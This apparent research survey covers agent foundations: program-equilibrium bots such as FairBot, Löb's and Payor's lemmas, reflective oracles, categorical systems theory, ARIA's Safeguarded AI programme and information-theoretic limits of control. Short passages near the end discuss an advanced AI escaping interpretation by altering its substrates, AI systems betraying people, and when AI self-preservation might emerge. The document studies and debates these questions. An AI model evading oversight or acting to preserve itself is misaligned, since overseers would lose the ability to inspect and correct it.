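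Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint record of several agents that respond to each other. The networks kept a separate belief for each agent, which a linear readout recovered almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers also tested whether the networks use these beliefs, which the 2024 experiment did not do. When they replaced a network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief, though this did not work for every process they tried. For five agents passing messages in a ring, separate beliefs need at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief needs 59,048. In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions from an observer raised the number of dimensions an optimal predictor needs from 8 to about 22.

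The agents in these experiments are random automata with a memory and no goals, and the transformer predicts their behaviour without interacting with them. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process can be described as agents responding to each other. Finding separate beliefs in a network is therefore evidence that agents give a compact description of the data, but not that agents produced it.

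## Which work on logic and idealised agents continued?

The agents in those experiments responded only to what the others did. MIRI's researchers had also studied agents that can read each other's programs before acting, and this work never stopped. Its main tools are still provability logic and Löb's theorem. Under Löb's theorem, if a formal system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it also proves the statement itself. Most people who use these tools now work outside MIRI, at universities or on their own.

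### FairBot

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. In this example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

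The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies get 2 each, and anyone who switches to another program gets at most 1. But Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced FairBot, a program that judges its opponent by behaviour rather than by the exact text of its code. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

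It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates if the other provably does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. The version below allows the two programs to have different code:

```
A    the first FairBot cooperates
B    the second FairBot cooperates
□P   there is a proof of P

1. □B → A  and  □A → B              (this is how the programs work)
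2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)         (a proof of both gives a proof of each)
3. □(A and B) → (A and B)           (from 1 and 2)
4. A and B                          (from 3, by Löb's theorem)
```

The result favours cooperation only because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the four lines shows that two of these trusting programs defect against each other. A trusting program also loses to FairBot. To cooperate, FairBot would need a proof that the trusting program finds no proof that FairBot defects. Arithmetic can't prove that any proof is missing without proving its own consistency, which it can't do, so FairBot defects. For the same reason, the trusting program can't prove that FairBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0.

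*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies reversals like these, in which designs that look hostile cooperate and designs that look friendly don't. It considers institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. The paper lists ten open problems and argues that game theory is poorly suited to this setting, because even the outcome of a single game is often counterintuitive.

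### PrudentBot and the cost of being fair

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could defect without risk. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

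The stronger system is arithmetic plus an axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists. Each row of the table gives one program's score against each opponent, including a copy of itself. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own.

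| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

PrudentBot wins here, but the totals depend on which programs enter. CliqueBot would win in a field with many CliqueBots. Barasz and colleagues tried to define a best program in some sense that doesn't depend on the field, and ran into several separate obstacles.

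Some test like the one against DefectBot is unavoidable, even though it looks arbitrary. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this type that never considers how its opponent treats third parties can cooperate with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

### FairBots with limited time

FairBot as defined here may have to search through infinitely many proofs. A real program has to limit its search, and Löb's theorem then no longer applies directly, but Critch's bounded version covers this case. Roughly, suppose a statement depends on a number k, and the system proves that a proof of at most f(k) symbols would make the statement true. If f grows faster than the logarithm of k, the system proves the statement for every sufficiently large k. The logarithm appears because writing k down in a proof takes about log k symbols. Two FairBots with a large enough limit on proof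 length therefore still cooperate, although Barasz and colleagues concede that programs like theirs are often very inefficient.

Simulation is an alternative to proof, but if two programs each simply run the other to see what it does, neither will ever finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the simulations go about 100 levels deep on average before one cooperates outright, and each level above then copies that cooperation. Against DefectBot, the program averages 0.99 instead of 1 because it occasionally cooperates.

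According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), simulating and proving FairBots also cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulating program always cooperates, then the proving program cooperates, and so the simulating program does too, whether it cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

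### Payor's lemma

James Payor, whose chocolate-taking programs were an attempt at the tiling problem, also found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. Critch published it in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The whole proof is short:

```
Payor's lemma: if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

1. x → (□x → x)           (true for every x)
2. □x → □(□x → x)         (from 1: a proof of x gives a proof of what follows from x)
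3. □x → x                 (from 2 and the assumption)
4. □(□x → x)              (because line 3 now has a proof)
5. x                      (from 4 and the assumption)
```

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the proof of Payor's lemma doesn't need a specially built sentence that refers to its own provability. By Critch's count, proving group cooperation takes about 6 lines with Payor's lemma and about 18 with Löb's theorem, including the proof of the theorem.

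In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". The statement □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it would cooperate if it verified that it would. If each member cooperates exactly when the group can verify its own trustworthiness, the lemma's assumption holds, so everyone cooperates.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (August 2026), by transhumanist_atom_understander, is an attempt to make this kind of reasoning easier to imagine from a player's point of view. It defines betrayal as defecting even though there is a proof that the other player cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it can't rule out that its opponent will betray it.

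Suppose you and I are both fair. If there is a proof that you cooperate, then there is a proof that you don't betray me, since you would have to defect to betray me. Because I am fair, I then cooperate. So I never betray you. You can work this out, so you cooperate, and by the same argument I do too.

The same writer had argued earlier for Payor's approach in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026). A Kripke frame is a diagram of possible worlds. Here the worlds represent levels of imagination, such as what I do, what I imagine you doing, and what I imagine you imagining about me. Ruling out defection between two of Payor's fair players requires going two worlds deep, whereas the writer had to go four deep for the original FairBots.

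### The same FairBot after all

In July 2026 a follow-up appeared under the title "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". *Is there only one FairBot* gives the reason. Let P mean that the player cooperates and Q that its opponent does:

```
original FairBot:   P ↔ □Q
Payor's version:    P ↔ □(□P → Q)
```

If Q has a proof, so does □P → Q, because Q implies it. For the converse, suppose □P → Q has a proof for an original FairBot. A proof of Q would give a proof that this FairBot cooperates, so □Q implies □P, and therefore □Q implies Q. By Löb's theorem, Q then has a proof. The two conditions hold in exactly the same cases, so the two FairBots behave identically against every opponent. Payor's version makes it easier to prove that two fair players cooperate, but proving that it is equivalent to the original still requires Löb's theorem.

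One question in the same post is whether every program of this type that is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and ignores third parties is equivalent to FairBot. A reader working with the language model Claude found an exception, a program that cooperates if there is a proof that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. It meets all three conditions, but PrudentBot defects against it because even the stronger of PrudentBot's proof systems can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot.

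No one in the discussion has found a satisfactory PrudentBot in Payor's style either. The Kripke frames writer suggested a player that imagines its opponent twice, once with a proof that the player cooperates and once with a proof that it defects. The player cooperates if the imagined opponent cooperates in the first case and defects in the second. But showing that a FairBot would defect in the second case requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent inside the imagined world, not just in the real one. The writer concluded that this seemed fatal.

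Another reader raised a more practical worry about players that run out of time. If a player defects whenever it fails to prove that defection would be punished, a weak reasoner will often defect against a stronger one and be punished for it. The reader preferred a player that cooperates when its search for a proof fails.

### Proof replaced by probability

As long as players reason by proof, Payor's version offers little that is new, because it is equivalent to FairBot. Demski is interested in players that are merely confident. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), he argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it depends on how strong each player's formal system is, even if both players are almost sure that both systems are sound. PrudentBot, for example, would no longer cooperate with itself if it ran both its tests in plain arithmetic. FairBots are less fragile,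 since many pairs that use different systems still cooperate.

Löb's theorem also fails if we read □x as "I give x a probability above 0.9". An agent that gives x a probability of 1% can be nearly certain of the statement "if I believe x, then x is true", because it doesn't believe x. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would imply that the agent does believe x.

Payor's proof works better under this reading than the usual proof of Löb's theorem. Line 2 of Payor's proof needs only the rule that whatever follows from x is at least as probable as x, and line 4 needs only that the agent gives its theorems a probability above 0.9. The usual proof also needs the rule that an agent believes b if it believes a and believes that a implies b. This rule fails, because if a and "a implies b" each have a probability of 0.92, b may have a probability as low as 0.84.

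Demski proved a probabilistic version of Payor's Lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* in March 2023. He conjectured that some form of the lemma works in many theories of how an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but called his theorem "very limited evidence" for this. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, from November 2023, extends the work and came out of a fellowship in which Demski was the mentor.

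The argument that Payor's player is the same as FairBot relies on Löb's theorem, so it fails here too, and the two players may turn out to be different. Demski does not yet have a general decision procedure. Critch's strategy requires cooperation to be defined in advance for the game, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem would have to work out that definition itself.

### Agents that hold true beliefs about each other

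FairBot reads its opponent's code. Players who can't do this have to form beliefs about each other, which is hard for AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment. If two AIXIs share a world, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI isn't computable, so neither agent's hypotheses include its true environment. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses doesn't help, because an agent that reasons over the larger set is a new agent, which that set doesn't include.

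Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other uses. It is difficult to find a set of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best strategies for players who reason over that set. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano worked on idealised agents at MIRI using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?" T may use randomness and may consult the oracle.

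```
answer "yes"           if T outputs 1 with probability greater than p
answer "no"            if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p
answer at random       is allowed in every other case
```

Random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering "no" would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the rules allow a random answer.

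An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions a and b, with utilities between 0 and 1. It writes a program that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the program simulates the world after a and outputs 1 with probability equal to the resulting utility. On tails, it simulates the world after b and outputs 0 with probability equal to the resulting utility. The program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when a has the higher expected utility, so the agent can choose by asking the oracle the single question of whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The agent is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is on the list of all such programs. Two such agents can each have the other among their hypotheses if they consult the same oracle.

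Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor extend this solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players who reason over the class. It also covers games whose rules the players don't know in advance. In those games, agents come close to playing an equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while.

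One of their theorems gives an oracle for programs with any finite number of possible outputs, not just 0 and 1. It is limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approach it by revising its guesses but can never confirm that a guess is final. The search builds the oracle in stages. Once it is on the right track, stage k sets each answer's probability to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, and all later stages together change that probability by at most 1/2ᵏ, which is about 0.001 after ten stages. But nobody can tell how long the search will take to get on the right track.

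Wyeth and his co-authors give agents a true hypothesis by enlarging the list of complete hypotheses until it covers the other agents, whereas Kosoy uses partial hypotheses. Wyeth's approach works only for agents with far more computing power than any real machine.

### Agents that predict themselves

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues also build on AIXI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), but their agents use one predictor for both observations and their own actions. People had long assumed that this obvious repair to AIXI would fail. An agent that is uncertain about its own next action can treat that action as evidence about other agents that run a similar program.

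Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma above assigns probability q to its opponent running the same program and so making the same move. Otherwise, the opponent's move is unrelated to the agent's. Cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 point if the programs match (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 point if they don't, whatever the opponent does, so the agent should cooperate if q is above 1/2. An AIXI-style agent treats its own action as a free input from outside, so it never draws this inference and always defects in a one-off game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that self-prediction allows forms of cooperation that such agents can't reach.

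This is the reasoning that evidential decision theory recommends, so it can go wrong in the same way as in the smoking example.

Interest in idealised agents of this sort has been growing. LessWrong posts tagged *agent foundations* include the announcement of a new group, AIXI Labs, on July 22, 2026, and an algorithm by Wyeth from August for mixing all computable probability measures. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who had written about self-distrusting agents in March, also published the first part of a series called "Two Paths from Logical Induction" in September 2026.

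### Reading programs in practice

People who enter real tournaments of this kind rarely use Löb's theorem. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview with Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament run on the prediction market site Manifold. Many entries searched the opponent's code for a string meaning "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. Filan doubts that this makes sense on reflection, since a defector can include the string too, but he thinks crude checks can be better than nothing for a program with little time to compute.

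Language models can read code without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses programs as the players' strategies, and a language model reads the opponent's program and rewrites its own player's program in response. The paper derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem as the ideal case. But its experiments use coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, in which the players mostly want the same thing, so they are weak evidence about games where a player can profit by deceiving the model that reads its program. A model that misreads a hostile program would cooperate and get a payoff of 0, which can't happen to a FairBot whose axioms are true.

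### What learning does not supply

FairBot's guarantee covers a single game against an opponent it has not met before, while a regret bound covers an average over many rounds. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agents also need many rounds, because they escape the five-and-ten problem by testing their options repeatedly. An agent that meets another system only once, with a great deal at stake, cannot learn from repeated trials.

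Practice can even mislead a learner whose opponent reads its code. Suppose an ordinary learning program plays FairBot many times and occasionally tries cooperating at random. FairBot cannot prove that the learner will cooperate in a given round, so it always defects. The learner gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it learns to always defect. Its data are accurate but cover only single moves, whereas FairBot responds to the whole program. Kosoy and Appel's theory can represent such an opponent, as it does the predictor in Newcomb's problem, but the agent would still need a true hypothesis about the opponent and enough rounds to find it.

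The logical approach instead requires that somebody can prove things about the opponent. This is realistic for a short program or perhaps for a formal contract. A trained network's weights are as easy to copy as source code, but nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will cooperate in every conversation it might have.

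## What has category theory contributed?

Proofs about large language models are infeasible partly because nobody knows how to divide a model into parts that can be checked separately. Checking all the parts together soon becomes infeasible too, since even ten parts with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Category theory, the mathematics of how things combine, offers a language for dividing up such problems.

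A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for combining an arrow from A to B with an arrow from B to C into an arrow from A to C. For example, the objects could be types of socket, and the arrows devices with a socket at each end. The rule then describes how to connect devices into larger ones, and a mathematician can ask which properties of the parts carry over to the whole.

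Garrabrant's Cartesian frames already used category theory. In May 2021 the Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory, held a summit with AI safety researchers. Hirsh writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the summit grew out of exchanges with MIRI researchers. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) describes a "hammer and nail situation", in which one side had tools for building abstractions and the other wanted better abstractions for thinking about agency.

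### Two tanks

Suppose a tank loses half its water every hour, and then a tap adds some. If the tank starts with at most 20 litres and the tap adds at most 10, the tank still holds at most 20 an hour later. A second tank drains in the same way, and a sensor makes its tap add as many litres each hour as the first tank held. If the second tank starts with at most 40 litres, it never exceeds 40, because each hour it keeps at most 20 and gains at most 20.

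Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give it a categorical form. In words, the checks are:

```
each part:   safe state, and input as assumed   ⇒  next state is safe
             safe state                         ⇒  output as guaranteed

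the wiring:  parts' guarantees, and the assumption about outside inputs

⇒  each part's assumption holds
             parts' guarantees                  ⇒  the whole's guarantee holds
```

Here the wiring check confirms that the first tank's guarantee of at most 20 litres meets the second tank's assumption, so nobody has to consider the two tanks together.

Now suppose a second sensor makes the first tank's tap add as much as the second tank held, so that the tanks form a loop. Either tank would empty with its tap off, but if both start with 10 litres in the loop, each holds 15 litres after one hour, 22.5 after two and about 76 after five. The wiring check correctly fails whatever limits we try, because each tank's limit would have to be at most half of the other's, which is impossible unless both are zero.

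So "compositional" means that a particular kind of property carries over to the combined system if the wiring passes particular checks. This doesn't provide a way to find the limits. A failed check also doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. For example, if an engineer had certified a 50-litre second tank only for inflows of up to 15, the check in the first arrangement would fail, even though that tank could never overflow. The proof applies only to the model, so a real tank can still overflow if a tap sticks.

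### Does the language prove anything new?

One objection to applied category theory is that it restates known results in harder words. The tank example needs only arithmetic, and Pnueli's method is decades old, but Capucci and Myers add an observation about the method's form. A machine consists of one function that gives its next state and another that gives its output, and the two conditions on a part have the same shape as these functions. A machine with a safety certificate is therefore itself a kind of machine, and the general rule for wiring machines together also combines their certificates.

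Capucci and Myers extend this to systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions, which are zero at a system's resting point and fall as the system settles, somewhat as energy does. They call this formulation novel, but their general method doesn't cover it, so they had to construct it separately. Their worked example re-derives the known result that stable systems stay stable when one feeds into the next.

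A better answer to the objection comes from categorical systems theory. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) explains that researchers in this area study how systems of many kinds, from differential equations to circuit diagrams, combine, without trying to agree on what a system is. Mathematicians at the Topos Institute describe a system's interface with polynomial functors, which work much like school polynomials. Suppose a vending machine has three working buttons when its display shows "ready" and one when it shows "sold out". Its interface is y³ + y, with a term for each display and an exponent for the number of working buttons. Squaring this gives y⁶ + 2y⁴ + y², the interface of two such machines side by side when a customer may press one button on either.

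In *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, Myers (2020) proved a general law about systems with such interfaces. Suppose a device has two steady states that show red and one that shows green. It feeds a second device, which has one steady state when it receives red and three when it receives green. Together they have 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 steady states. Doing this calculation for every input and output at once is matrix multiplication.

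Anyone could check that case by hand, but Myers's law applies to any behaviour that can be defined by a map into the system from a fixed test system. A steady state corresponds to a map from a system that never changes, a trajectory corresponds to a map from a clock, and a periodic orbit corresponds to a map from a clock that returns to its starting point. The law is probably the best candidate for a theorem first obtained in this way, since even stating it requires maps between systems. It doesn't replace a stability analysis, however. For the looped tanks, it gives the steady state in which both are empty, but doesn't show that a single spilled litre would grow into a flood.

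### Games without maximisers

Jules Hedges and others apply category theory to game theory. An open game is a fragment of a game whose players' payoffs depend on parts not yet specified. It comes with a rule that gives its equilibria for each way of completing the game.

Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax* (2023), from a project that Wentworth helped to mentor, uses selection functions to rebuild game theory for AI safety, so that players don't have to maximise anything. A selection function takes a task, which assigns an outcome to each option, and returns the options the player would accept. Choosing the option with the highest utility is one example. A set of choices is an equilibrium if each player accepts its own choice given the others'.

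In the last section's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If each player accepts any option that pays at least 2, or the best one available if none does, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and mutual defection remains one. But players who maximise a utility that stops rising at 2 would have the same equilibria, so selection functions add nothing here that a different utility function couldn't.

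A difference does appear in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, a 2014 paper on selection functions that compares equilibria defined by the options players accept with equilibria defined by the outcomes they accept. The two definitions agree for maximisers, but in general the first is stricter. For example, if two of three voters choose A, and the third cares only about having voted for the winner but votes for B, she could still accept the outcome but not her vote. A utility function over winners can't represent her preferences, because A wins whatever she does, but one over pairs of votes and winners can, so the benefit is again mostly convenience.

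Selection functions can also be combined. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva showed that combining the selection functions of players who move in turn computes an equilibrium in which no player would want to change plans at any later point. In *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018), Bolt, Hedges and Zahn studied players who may accept several moves. Bolt proved a negative result about that extension in *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory* (2019).

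Combining each player's acceptable moves can go wrong when a player is indifferent between outcomes. Suppose the first player gets 1 by going right, while going left lets an indifferent second player give him 3 or 0. Going right is reasonable if he expects 0, and going left is reasonable if he expects 3. But combining the acceptable moves also allows left followed by 0, which he would have avoided had he expected it.

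### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They proved the claim in the title only for regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, as the mathematician John Baez and Wentworth pointed out in blog posts. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every regulator by changing what it means to have a model.

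Virgo and colleagues start with an agent, an environment, and a "good set" of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the system never leaves once inside, which they call a regulating set. When the agent is in a particular state, an observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that agent state.

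Consider a thermostat meant to keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19 or below, "warm" at 22 or above and "fine" in between. A cold reading turns the heater on, a warm one turns it off, and a fine one changes nothing. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it cycles between 19 and 22 for ever, which gives these beliefs:

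| Heater | Attributed belief (°C) | Reading | What follows from belief and reading | New setting | New attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | Fine | 20 or 21 | On | 19, 20 or 21 |
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | Warm | 22 | Off | 20, 21 or 22 |
| Off | 20, 21 or 22 | Fine | 20 or 21 | Off | 20, 21 or 22 |
| Off | 20, 21 or 22 | Cold | 19 | On | 19, 20 or 21 |

The new belief includes every possibility that follows from the old belief and the reading. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. They prove that a set is a regulating set if and only if the beliefs read off from it update consistently in this way, are not all empty, and always imply that the agent's goal is met. The theorem also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and the beliefs are still about its environment.

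A regulator succeeds exactly when it "has a model", so learning that it has one tells us nothing beyond the fact that it succeeds. Even a doorstop has a model, but it has only one state, so its beliefs never change, and Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial. They have no measure yet of where a system lies between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, though an AI researcher would need one to tell genuine world models from trivial ones.

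The observer also chooses the boundary of the agent, the good set and the regulating set, so the theorem can't reveal an unknown goal inside a trained network, as Wentworth wants a theory of agency to do. It covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say an extension to random systems isn't obvious. Its proof uses only elementary set theory, though category theory inspired the definition of an interpretation.

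### Safeguarded AI

The largest investment in these methods is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. On the online forum *Category Theory* (2026), Baez puts its budget at £59 million and says that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory are involved. He says the programme is about telling an AI system precisely what to do and checking that it does exactly that, which isn't exactly alignment.

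David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It combined a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a machine-checkable proof that a proposed action or controller meets the specification. For the tanks, the model is the rules for draining and filling, the specification is that nothing overflows, and the proof is the limits 20 and 40 with a few lines of arithmetic. An untrusted AI system could find the limits by any means, because checking them is easy. This also avoids the Löbian obstacle, since the checker is a fixed program that never has to approve a successor. The guarantee covers only what the AI system produces, and only as far as the model is accurate.

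Category theory was meant to provide a common language for the models. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists some of the projects ARIA funded, including Fabio Zanasi's work on complete sets of rules for diagrams of random processes. ARIA also supported Capucci and Myers's paper. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations", arguing that circuits, graphs and many other modelling languages are all diagrams of the same general kind. Ammann wants the common language to cover neural networks, continuous physics, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

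The rest of the plan has changed a great deal. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for research on AI systems that would use these tools, but the agency then cancelled it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so the capabilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA spent the money on the tools instead. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs it.

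The second change matters more for AI safety. The original aim was an international agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check proofs of safety. Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids. It could protect a grid from attacks by an AI system, but it wouldn't make that system safer. Ammann also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

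### Concepts that survive new hardware

Safeguarded AI aims to find one language for expressing every model, while the researcher Sahil is working on what should happen when no fixed description lasts. Researchers who interpret a network's weights and activations assume a fixed architecture, and therefore a fixed operating system and hardware. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* raises the concern that an advanced AI system could disrupt these layers, which it calls substrates, and so escape interpretation. For example, a deception test that reads one network's activations would be useless on a system that computed differently.

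One response is to identify a system by its goals instead of its structure. Manifund's *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality* is a funding proposal to develop diagrams for reasoning about things that are "better defined by where they're heading". The work is part of the research on high-actuation spaces, which are media that easily take whatever form somebody wants. *What, if not agency?*, an explanation of Sahil's ideas, gives paint and computers as examples. The project relies on category theory but has so far produced mainly essays and plans.

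Live theory, Sahil's other proposal, moves away from fixed definitions. Sahil expects a short period in which AI is only mildly creative but cheap and fast enough to turn informal instructions into formal ones wherever people need them. Researchers could then write an informal account of deception, and AI systems would turn it into one definition for a chatbot and a different one for a trading program. Researchers would not need a single definition that fits every case, but nothing would guarantee that the separate definitions captured the same idea.

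Sahil's plan also requires AI systems to translate honestly. *What, if not agency?* acknowledges that the plan makes sense only if AI systems don't decide to betray people during this period. Sahil argues that they won't because of what their concerns refer to. The body of a person simulated on a computer would regulate its simulated temperature but ignore the temperature of the processor it depended on. He therefore expects competent self-preservation to develop later than other abilities. *What, if not agency?* is sceptical. It suggests that a simulated person could redirect such concerns with little work, and sees no reason why AI systems should take especially long to learn to protect themselves.

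## What has been borrowed from biology, physics and social science?

Demski and Garrabrant, like others at MIRI, started from AIXI, an ideal reasoner. Sahil's argument about self-preservation starts from living bodies instead. Other researchers now start from existing agents, such as cells, animals, firms and states, and ask how they arise and what holds them together.

AIXI has a single goal and a fixed boundary, but it is less clear whether an ant colony is one agent or many. No ant knows the colony's plan, yet the colony sends more workers to richer food and finds a way round a blocked path. An economist can model the colony as a market in which the strength of a scent trail works like a price, and a biologist can model it as one organism. Both models may predict the colony well, so a theory of existing agents also has to explain when a collection of parts counts as one agent.

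### What a controller has to know

The most exact import comes from physics and control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much entropy a controller can remove from a system. A blind controller acts without looking at the system's state, as a handbrake does, and a measuring controller lets its action depend on what it observes. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's action:

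```
H(X) − H(X′)  ≤  B + I(X;C)

B       the most entropy that any blind controller could remove,
        whatever distribution the system started from
I(X;C)  the information that the controller's action carries about X
```

Beyond B, then, each bit of entropy removed requires at least one bit of information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), point out that a measuring controller, once it has its reading, behaves like a blind one that starts from a narrower distribution. A short proof follows from this:

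```
1. H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B              (given its reading, the controller acts blindly)
2. H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C)                   (forgetting C can't reduce uncertainty)
3. H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B  (from 1 and 2)
                = I(X;C) + B
```

Their simplest example is a single bit that the controller can only flip or leave alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither move makes a blind controller's result more predictable, so B is 0.

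| Controller | Information about the bit | Chance of 0 afterwards | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flips | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips at random | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips when a sensor that errs one time in ten reads 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Flips when a perfect sensor reads 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |

The unreliable sensor is like the friend from the beginning of this report, who misreports one coin toss in ten. The controller reduces the bit's entropy by the full amount of information the sensor provides. If the controller also had a move that sets the bit to 0, it could remove the whole bit of entropy without any information.

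The theorem also limits control of chaotic systems. If a system doubles every small error at each step, a controller has to measure it to within half a millimetre to hold it within a millimetre, which takes one bit of information per step. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the theorem from entropy to more general convex measures of cost. The same paper applies an information-theoretic treatment of control to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

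### Does optimisation require a model?

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post from December 2025, presents the theorem as a step towards a result about agents. If something removes more entropy from its surroundings than any blind policy could, it must have information about them. For example, noise-cancelling headphones reduce noise more than earplugs, which work blindly, but only because the headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

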